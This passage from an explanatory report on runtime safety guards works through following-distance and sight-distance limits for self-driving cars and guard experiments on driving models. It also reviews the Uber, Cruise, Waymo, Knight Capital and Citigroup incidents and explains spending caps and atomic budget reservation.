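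The guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and the tests also assume correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues argue that the last assumption matters little, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. That is reasonable for an isolated fault, but drift can affect lane and obstacle detection at once. Both use the same sensor inputs, so snow might hide the lane markings and also confuse the obstacle detector. The graph shows only that neither function feeds into the other, not that they fail independently.

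Their own formulas show what is at stake if both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault alone makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing stops it, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault corrupts the guard. The chance of an unsafe plan is then:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no guard
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex

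With made-up values of f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56. Synergistic Simplex is much better than no guard, but in this case it provides only half the protection of Perception Simplex. Whether the extra completed journeys are worth the lost protection depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together, which the experiments did not measure.

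## Bounding a self-driving car's commands

A car's stopping distance depends on its speed, its brakes and the road surface, not on the software that drives it. Turning that distance into a bound is difficult because engineers must decide what to assume about other drivers and measure how far away they are.

### A safe following distance

Much of the work on driving guardrails builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and derived five rules for a car: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited,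 and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

These rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision, but a car that follows them can still be in one. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, it can't stop other cars from swerving into it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer rules to test mileage. Showing by test driving alone that a car causes no more than one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again if somebody changed a single line of the planning software. A bound that engineers have proved separately still holds after such a change, and the same reasoning applies to drift.

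The rule about not hitting anyone from behind covers the worst case that a driver should reasonably expect. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating throughout its reaction time, then brakes at a rate it can count on. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while reacting and then brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

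Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

- While reacting, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- Braking from 21 m/s takes another 21² ÷ (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres.
- The front car stops in 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, about two seconds of driving. If a wet road reduces its braking to 3 m/s², the gap grows to 58.8 metres.

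The wet-road figure is cautious because it allows for the front car still being able to brake at 8 m/s². If the water limits that car to 6 m/s², 50.4 metres is enough, but the rear car cannot determine the state of the front car's brakes and tyres.

The choice of B affects traffic as well as safety. If B is infinite, the rear car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. It would then need 65.4 metres in the dry example, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic. If B is too low, a front car that brakes harder than expected can cause a crash. They argue that regulators should set these parameters, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

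When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate by no more than *a* during the reaction time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not move off while the gap is too short. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. Each dangerous episode begins when the gap is only just long enough, and the response gets the car to the next safe moment without a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, to check this reasoning. It proves that the rules prevent collisions for motion along the lane and carries the proof over to working code.

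The rule is easy to turn into a guard, which calculates a separate limit on the self-driving car's acceleration for each nearby car and applies the lowest. This works only because the rules were chosen so that they can't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front.

When two cars drive towards each other, the gap between them must cover both stopping distances. Two cars approaching at 20 m/s each, with the same reaction time, acceleration and braking as before, need 131 metres between them.

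### Driving no faster than the car can see

A car also has to be able to stop for something that it hasn't detected yet. If it can see D metres ahead, its reaction distance and braking distance together must fit within D:

vρ + v² ÷ 2b ≤ D.

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ −bρ + √(b²ρ² + 2bD).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², this becomes v ≤ −2 + √(4 + 8D). The limit is 20 m/s at 60 metres of visibility and 16 m/s at 40 metres.

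| Visibility | Top speed, braking at 4 m/s² | Top speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 26.4 m/s | 23.0 m/s |
| 60 m | 20.0 m/s | 17.5 m/s |
| 40 m | 16.0 m/s | 14.1 m/s |
| 20 m | 10.8 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 7.2 m/s | 6.4 m/s |

These limits assume that the obstacle is standing still and that the car holds its speed while it reacts. If the car might keep accelerating at 2 m/s² for that half second, as in the following rule, the limits at 60 and 40 metres fall to about 19 and 15 m/s.

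The guard needs a source for D that still works in fog. The Tesla crashes that US regulators are investigating suggest what can go wrong if a car relies on the same cameras to see the road and to detect when they can't see it.

Parked vehicles shorten D even in clear weather. In January 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) after a driverless taxi injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. If a child can appear 8 metres ahead, the formula allows 6.2 m/s (22 km/h), and at 5 metres it allows 4.6 m/s (17 km/h). A car that applied these limits beside every parked vehicle would drive very slowly through most cities. RSS therefore relies on reasonable assumptions about what other people will do, such as that more children will be in the road outside a school in the morning than on a motorway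 at night.

### When the measured gap is wrong

The following-distance rule protects the car only if the guard receives the true gap. Suppose the rule requires 40.4 metres and the actual gap is 35. If the perception software reports 45, the guard lets the car keep accelerating.

If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres. The rear car has 35 + 25 = 60 metres in which to stop, but it needs 65.4. It travels 10.25 metres while reacting, which leaves 49.75 for braking. It therefore hits the front car at √(21² − 2 × 4 × 49.75) = 6.6 m/s, or 24 km/h, even though the guard has applied its rule correctly throughout.

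An error in the front car's speed has a similar effect. If that car is travelling at 15 m/s when the software reports 20, it stops in 14 metres instead of 25, and the safe gap is 51.3 metres.

A margin for perception error, as in the earlier lane-detector example, can compensate for such errors. If the software never overstates a gap by more than 10 metres, the guard can subtract 10 metres from every reading. It would then treat the reported 45 metres as 35 and make the car brake. However, when the readings are accurate, the car follows at 50 metres even though 40 would be enough.

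Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate sensing errors that affect safety from those that only make the ride less comfortable. They want at least two independent sensing systems to be able to detect any object. They estimate that this would reduce the driving data needed to validate the sensing from about a billion hours to about 100,000. The reduction depends on the systems failing independently rather than from a common cause.

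### Five rules around a frozen driving model

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested a guard of this kind on TransFuser v6, a neural network that turns camera, lidar and radar data into driving commands. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a neural network proposes and explicit rules dispose. The researchers did not retrain the network. Their guard checks its commands just before they reach the car, using five rules:

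- Don't drive into an obstacle on the planned path.
- Keep to the speed limit.
- Stop for red lights.
- Yield to pedestrians who are in the road ahead or about to enter it.
- Steer less sharply at higher speeds, so that the tyres keep their grip.

The command has two parts. The first, u, runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and the second is the steering. The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a limit on u. With d metres to the stop line, after subtracting a buffer, and braking b, the highest speed from which the car can stop is √(2bd). The guard compares this with the car's speed v:

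u ≤ (√(2bd) − v) ÷ c,

where c is a constant that converts a difference in speed into a pedal position. The guard also keeps the limit between −1 and 1. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the line at 15 m/s, with b = 4 and c = 5 (made-up values). The highest safe speed is 12.6 m/s, so the limit on u is about −0.47. If the network proposes gentle acceleration, the guard brakes at nearly half force. If the network is already braking at −0.6, the guard leaves the command alone.

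When several rules apply, the strictest limit wins. The guard then uses projection to cut each part of the command to its limit.

Like Synergistic Simplex, the guard is designed not to brake for parked cars outside the car's path. Its obstacle rule therefore checks only a corridor around the network's planned path, and narrows that corridor if the path appears to go around something. One of the rule's two detectors combines camera detections with speeds from the radar, and the other treats any solid radar return as an obstacle. In one test, the network accelerated towards a painted wall that it mistook for open road, and the guard stopped the car.

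The guard still gets much of its information from the driving network, including the object detections, the map of the surroundings and the planned path. The radar helps when the network doesn't recognize an object, but the corridor determines which radar returns count. If drift made the network plan a path that only appeared to avoid an obstacle, the guard might treat the obstacle as harmless.

### What the guard gained and what it cost

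The researchers tested the guard in a driving simulator on 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres, and ran each route with three random seeds. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road. The familiar route uses objects and layouts like those the network met in training, while the altered route changes their appearance and arrangement. This imitates drift in the inputs but doesn't test a new version of the network.

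| Measure | Familiar, network alone | Familiar, with guard | Altered, network alone | Altered, with guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate (routes completed cleanly) | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score (progress, reduced for each infraction) | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Combined score (harmonic mean of the two) | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

With the guard, about 32 more of the 300 runs on altered routes succeeded. On familiar routes the guard did slight harm, because it sometimes intervened when the network was driving well. Since it can only remove options, it can't improve a good command. It did more harm on Bench2Drive, a second benchmark that was very familiar to the network, where the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

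The unguarded scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and the guarded ones from the researchers' own runs of the same network, so differences between the two set-ups may explain a little of the change. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also emphasize that the combined score fell by only 9.8% from familiar to altered routes with the guard, against 18.4% without it. Some of that improvement arises because the guarded system scored lower on familiar routes. Its score on altered routes is 12% below the unguarded network's score on familiar ones.

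Collisions became rarer in every category, but the car drove much more slowly:

| Event | Network alone | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% of routes | 3.0% |
| Collision with fixed scenery | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Timeouts, where the car fails to finish in the time allowed, rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. If each percentage is based on 300 runs, vehicle collisions fell from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. Collisions with scenery fell from 45 to 23, which is less likely to be chance.

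The driving score hardly moved because it penalizes both collisions and stalled journeys, and the guard reduced the first but increased the second. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a crash as different kinds of outcome. That seems right when the stop keeps a pedestrian from being hit, but frequent stops can also harm people. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, drew complaints about stranded cars almost from the start, and critics accused its vehicles of obstructing emergency services, according to Smart Cities Dive.

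Many of the timeouts happen because the guard can block unsafe commands but cannot plan a better path. In one example, the network plans a path into the oncoming lane. No command that follows the path is allowed, so the guard stops the car. A better driver would have waited for a gap or chosen another way round, but the guard receives only the command for the present instant and can only brake harder or steer less. To find a good route around an obstacle, software has to compare whole paths over several seconds and predict how other drivers will respond to each. A guard that did this would be a second planner, with all the complexity that the guard was meant to avoid.

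### Conditions, budgets and the rest of the journey

A fixed set of rules may also not account for how well the car's own equipment is working. MoDALAS, a 2023 framework for autonomous vehicles with learned components, addresses this with a goal model, which breaks a purpose such as arriving safely into smaller goals. The vehicle evaluates these goals against current conditions as it drives, and adapts if a learned component can't be expected to meet its goal.

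For example, one goal might be to detect pedestrians early enough to brake for them. If fog reduces the detector's reliable range to 30 metres, the visibility formula gives a maximum speed of 13.6 m/s. A car travelling at 16 m/s would then fail this goal and have to slow down, even if no pedestrian was near. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes the general principle that software keeps the model synchronized with the running system, so that checks can work on the model instead of the full program. Engineers have to retest the link between fog and range for each new version of the detector.

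A car can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. Suppose an electric delivery van has 12 kilometres of charge left and 10 kilometres to go, and its planner proposes a detour that adds 3 kilometres. The detour is safe in traffic, so a guard that checks only speed and distance from other traffic would accept it, and the van would run out of charge a kilometre short.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a guard that checks each command before the car carries it out. The guard represents the mission as the checkpoints the car must visit, its destination, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel budget. It predicts the next H steps and accepts the command only if, at every step, the car remains safe in traffic and can still finish the mission. Otherwise it switches to a fallback that keeps the car in its lane and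 slows it down.

In a simple motorway simulator, the researchers gave a planner faulty commands, such as to skip a checkpoint or enter a forbidden area. They ran each system 108 times.

| System | Missions completed | Rate of restricted-area violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | 44% | 0.31 |
| Simplex switch that checks traffic safety | 44% | 0.31 |
| Monitor that checks the mission's present state | 44% | 0.29 |
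| Guard that looks ahead at traffic and mission | 73% | 0.15 |

The monitor that checked only the present state intervened about 30 times per run, but the car completed no more missions than it did with the unguarded planner. By the time a rule is broken, the car may already have missed its checkpoint or used too much fuel. Looking one step ahead gave a 52% success rate, and looking four steps ahead gave 72%. Looking further ahead than that made almost no difference.

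In runs without faults, the guard also wrongly refused 8% of feasible commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11% at six steps and 2% at eight. This rise and fall has no obvious explanation. The mission success rates in this test were all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the test involved only a few runs.

Thirty of the guarded missions in the main test failed, all after the fallback had taken over. In nine of them, the guard had detected the problem late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system needs a better way to recover, including the ability to plan a new route. The five-rule guard had the same limitation at the oncoming lane.

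### Tempe, 2018: a guard that was switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo run by Uber, with an operator in the driver's seat, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

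The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which worked when a person drove but not when Uber's computer did. Uber officials said they had disabled it because it was incompatible with their self-driving system, Streetsblog USA reported. Two systems that can both brake need a rule about which one takes priority. Uber gave its own system priority by turning off the Volvo's, which didn't depend on Uber's software.

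Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. But it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. It kept changing its classification of her. *Blind Spot*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the software didn't recognize that she was moving into the car's path. It recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

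Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. The delay was meant to prevent hard stops for false alarms, and it gave the software time to confirm the hazard or the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.

A rough calculation shows how much difference that second made. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the car was about 21 metres from Herzberg when it recognized the emergency. Full braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 23 metres. If the brakes had worked instantly, the car would have hit her at about 4 m/s. If they had taken 0.3 seconds to build up force, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s, still far below the actual speed.

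Uber added the delay because test cars that brake for plastic bags get hit from behind. The delay reduced false alarms but also weakened the car's response to real hazards, and Uber relied on the operator to make up for it. She was looking at a phone, and the alert came a fifth of a second before the crash, too late for a person to do much.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber made this estimate itself, already knowing the details of the crash. The estimate also concerns better recognition, so it is little evidence of what the car would do the next time recognition failed.

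### San Francisco, 2023: a safety response that did harm

In the Cruise case, the car's safety response was dangerous in the situation it faced. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

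Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The taxi's software had mistaken the impact for one from the side and failed to locate the woman, most of whose body was out of the lidar's view. An engineering analysis described by Carrier Management (2024) found that the car could have made an emergency stop and stayed in place, but it moved towards the kerb "for safety".

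The choice of fallback therefore depended on the perception system just when perception had failed. A more robust rule would keep the car still after any impact until a person has confirmed that nobody is near the wheels. This rule needs only a sensor that registers an impact, and the software doesn't have to work out where the impact came from. The car would sometimes block a lane after a scraped bumper, but that is better than moving with a person underneath. The car can still pull over for a flat battery or a failed camera.

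### School buses and a rule with no grey area

Drivers in most of the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Although this rule is clear, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has repeatedly had trouble following it.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have long had a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

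This is an example of drift from a new model version. Nobody had changed the school bus rule or the priority vehicle feature, but the predictions the feature acted on had changed. Waymo knew of no collisions and of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a bus took precedence over getting out of the way. In effect, it ranked two conflicting rules, as nuTonomy did with its rulebooks.

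The violations continued, and one had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered no. The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

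Here the remote assistant's answer removed the protection. A guard could prevent a single mistaken answer from releasing the car by holding it in place until its own sensors had registered, for several seconds, that the lights were off and the arms folded away. The car would then occasionally wait behind a bus with broken lights, so somebody would need a slower way to override the hold, perhaps with a second person checking the video. But the car's question suggests that its software had not clearly identified what was ahead. A guard can enforce the rule in such a case only if it treats a possible school bus as a real one.

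In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 update had fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone detects it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

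### Restricting where the car may drive

When a company can't yet fix a fault in its cars' perception, it can keep them away from places where the fault matters. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate, which can cover roads, weather and speeds.

Waymo restricted its cars' driving as an interim measure in two recalls in 2026. One recall concerned software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. The other recall concerned cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving in the interim, according to NHTSA.

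These blunt bounds make Waymo give up rides that most of its cars would have completed safely. But a ban on freeways needs only a map and the car's position, so it works even if the software can't distinguish a construction zone from an open lane. A weather restriction is less reliable, because a road can stay flooded after the rain has stopped.

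## Capping spending, volume and trading

Spending is easier to bound than driving because the quantity being limited is in the company's own records. The online shop's guard only has to count offers, which is simpler than estimating the distance to a pedestrian. Working out how much a cap helps once the model has drifted is harder, as is keeping the count accurate when many actions happen at once.

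### What a cap saves

Suppose the shop has grown to 100,000 customers and caps its $20 offers at 10,000 a month. The churn model normally selects 8,000 customers, which costs $160,000. If the model drifts and selects 25,000, the cap limits the month's cost to $200,000 instead of $500,000.

The cap does not improve the choices. Suppose 5,000 of the 25,000 selected customers would really leave. If the offers go out in arbitrary order, each selected customer has a 40% chance of getting one, so the shop reaches about 2,000 of the 5,000. The other 8,000 offers go to people who would have stayed. The shop pays $100 for each leaver it reaches, the same as it would without the cap.

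Whether the cap helps the shop therefore depends on what a leaver is worth. Suppose every leaver who gets an offer stays. If each is worth $60, the shop loses $200,000 without the cap and $80,000 with it. If each is worth $150, the campaign makes money despite the drift, and the cap reduces the gain from $250,000 to $100,000. A cap limits how much the shop can lose, but it can also reduce profit in a month when the drifted campaign still makes money.

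Sending offers to the highest-scoring customers first is better than sending them in arbitrary order if drift hasn't changed how customers rank. For example, if the supplier's new version raises every score by the same amount, the top 10,000 still include the 8,000 customers the old version would have selected.

But suppose a pipeline fault wipes the visit history of 17,000 loyal customers. They seem to have stopped visiting, so the model ranks them above the 8,000 it would have selected anyway. If all 5,000 leavers are among those 8,000, ranking by score sends every offer to a loyal customer, while arbitrary order would have reached 2,000 leavers. A shop that can't tell which kind of drift it has is probably better off switching to its fallback rule when the model hits the cap.

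Drift can also waste 2,000 offers a month, or $40,000, without exceeding the cap, because a normal month uses 8,000.

### Minimums and pacing

Drift can also make a model select too few customers. If the churn model selects only 500, the shop saves $150,000 on offers, loses customers it could have kept, and never hits the cap. A minimum, such as 4,000 offers a month, would reveal the shortfall.

An alert is usually the best response to a shortfall, because the shop may have had a good month with few customers at risk. If the guard does make up the shortfall, using the fallback rule to pick the extra customers is safer than taking the next-highest scores from a model that has just become suspect.

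A model that selects too many customers also uses up a monthly cap early. At about 833 offers a day, the shop would run out on day 12. Pacing spreads the budget out. If B is the budget for a period of T days, the total by day t must satisfy

total by day t ≤ B × t/T + s,

where s is some slack for busy days. With B = 10,000, T = 30 and s = 600, the allowance grows by 333 offers a day. The normal model needs about 267 a day and stays within it. The drifted model reaches the limit on day 2, after 1,267 offers. The shop finds out ten days sooner and still has most of its budget.

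Pacing can delay justified offers when there is a genuine surge in at-risk customers. Suppose a competitor's flash sale puts 3,000 customers at risk on day 10, when the shop has already sent 2,400 offers. The monthly cap would allow all 3,000 new offers that day, but the paced limit allows only 1,533. Someone should be able to release more of the month's money early, after checking that the customers are really at risk.

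Unused allowance also builds up. By day 25, the normal model has left about 1,667 offers unused, and a model that starts drifting then can make them within a few days. A separate daily limit prevents this.

### Reserving money before acting

All these limits assume that the guard knows how much the system has already spent. This can go wrong when two processes use the same budget. Suppose $100 is left, and each process wants to spend $80:

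1. Process A checks the balance and finds $100.
2. Process B checks the balance and finds $100.
3. A spends $80.
4. B spends $80.

Suppose two processes each check a $100 budget before either has spent anything, and each then spends $80. Together they spend $160, which is $60 over budget, although each check was correct when it ran. Ten such processes could overspend by $700. Drift that leads a model to propose more actions makes this more likely, because more actions are under way at once.

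The solution is to check and reserve the money in a single step that no other process can interrupt. In a database, one command can do this:

```
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 80
WHERE spent + reserved + 80 <= cap;
```

The database lets only one process at a time change the row. A's command reserves $80. When B's command runs, only $20 is free, so the condition fails and the guard rejects the purchase. The guard moves A's $80 from "reserved" to "spent" once A has paid, or releases it if the purchase falls through. If the final price is uncertain, the guard should reserve the most the purchase could cost and release the difference afterwards.

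Splitting the $100 between the two processes in advance, as with the servers' offer allowances during an outage, would also prevent overspending. But with $50 each, neither process could approve an $80 purchase, even though the shop could afford it.

Reservation alone can't solve the problem created by a crash between paying and recording the payment. As Ma and Wu (2026) explain in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, the records look the same after the restart whether or not the payment went through. If the system tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the supplier may never get the money. The system needs outside help, such as a payment service that ignores repeated requests or one that can report for certain whether the first request succeeded. Until the system has an answer, the guard should keep the money reserved.

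### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 45 minutes of unintended trades. The cause was a software fault rather than a drifting model, but a limit on a firm's total exposure works the same way whatever produces the orders. Knight had not connected its limits to anything that could stop the orders.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller pieces and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending pieces once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could then keep sending pieces after the order was filled.

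In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but not the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with this flag arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending pieces of orders that had already been filled.

The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. A simple rule against sending out more shares than customers had ordered would have caught this. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

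The unwanted trades collected in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the $6.65 billion of positions built up evenly, they passed that limit in about a second. The limit did not stop the trading because Knight had not linked it to the software that sent orders. When a fault is this large, the exact limit matters much less than whether it can stop orders. A $2 million limit might have tripped on ordinary days, but even a linked limit of $100 million would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

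Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so viewers had to remember them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened but couldn't quickly work out where they came from. Before trading began, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

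Knight's engineers made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. An automatic limit would have stopped the router and given them time to find the fault.

### What the US market access rule requires

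Knight was already under a legal duty to have such limits. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. Knight's settlement order sets out its requirements and how Knight fell short of them:

| Requirement | What Knight had |
| --- | --- |
| Block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit | Limits for some accounts and trading groups, with no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
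| Block orders outside set limits on price or size, both singly and over a short period | Checks before orders reached the router, but not enough on what left it |
| Block orders that appear to be duplicates | No comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Review the controls at least once a year, with a certificate from the chief executive | Reviews that never considered a router fault, and a certificate that mentioned only "processes" |

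The rule also requires controls for compliance with other regulations and a written description of the whole system. Each broker chooses its own numbers for the kinds of limit the rule specifies.

The controls have to work before an order enters the market. The SEC also criticised Knight for position limits that ignored orders already sent but not yet filled. Those orders are like the $80 that process A has reserved but not spent. A firm that counts only completed trades can commit itself to far more than its limit before its count reaches that limit.

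Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm had many more working controls than Knight when one of its traders made a typing error on 2 May 2022. Some blocked orders, while others gave warnings that the trader could dismiss. Two British regulators investigated, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the controls in detail.

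The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. He or she typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The order system had these limits:

| Limit | Level | Could the trader dismiss it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of one order | $2 billion | No |
| Shares in one order | 200 million | No |
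| Value of one order | $50 million | Yes |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | Yes |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Yes |

The two limits that the trader couldn't dismiss blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion. The rest of the basket, worth $196 billion, got through because no hard limit applied to the basket's total value. A limit of $2 billion on each of 349 orders allows a basket of up to $698 billion. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. According to the FCA, such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket.

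The 711 warnings appeared in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the dismissible ones with one click, without scrolling. A pop-up like this looks much the same whether it lists twenty breaches or hundreds, so it hides how serious the problem is. A better design would have shown the total first and required a second person to approve the override.

Missing market data made the error harder to catch. The trader had checked the basket's value in a field on the screen, but the system had no price for the index and used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected. The warning about the basket's total value also lacked data, and reported only that it could not find the value. This looks like a common-cause failure, in which one gap in the data disabled both a person's check and the software's. The software's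 check also failed open, meaning that it did not block the order when it lacked data. A limit that can't calculate the amount it checks should block the order, at least when the order can move a market.

A final window did show the correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Later controls caught most of what was left:

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
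| Blocked by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders 14 minutes after placing them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by about 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

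Pacing kept the damage from being much worse. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day in line with normal trading volumes, so less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached it went to market in those 14 minutes. The algorithm was meant to get a good price, but it also gave the trader time to find the error.

One automatic limit was too loose. It suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The limit suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Leest and colleagues describe how teams lose track of such choices in machine learning, where engineers often record the reasons for a monitoring rule only in chat messages or personal notes.

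The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later.

Within two weeks Citigroup added a hard limit of $4 billion on each basket and lowered the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. It also returned the price threshold to 5% and added a hard limit based on each stock's daily trading. The basket limit is still about 69 times the intended trade, so the other controls have to catch any mistake that isn't huge. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total.

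Neither this incident nor Knight's involved a drifting model. The same limits would apply to a model that suddenly proposed 7,000 times too much, but the model couldn't detect its mistake and cancel the order.

### Language models with a shop to run

Companies have begun to let language models spend money directly. In these systems, called agents, a language model decides what to do and uses tools such as a web browser to do it. Agents are harder to limit than the churn model because they can lose money in many ways, including some their designers never listed.

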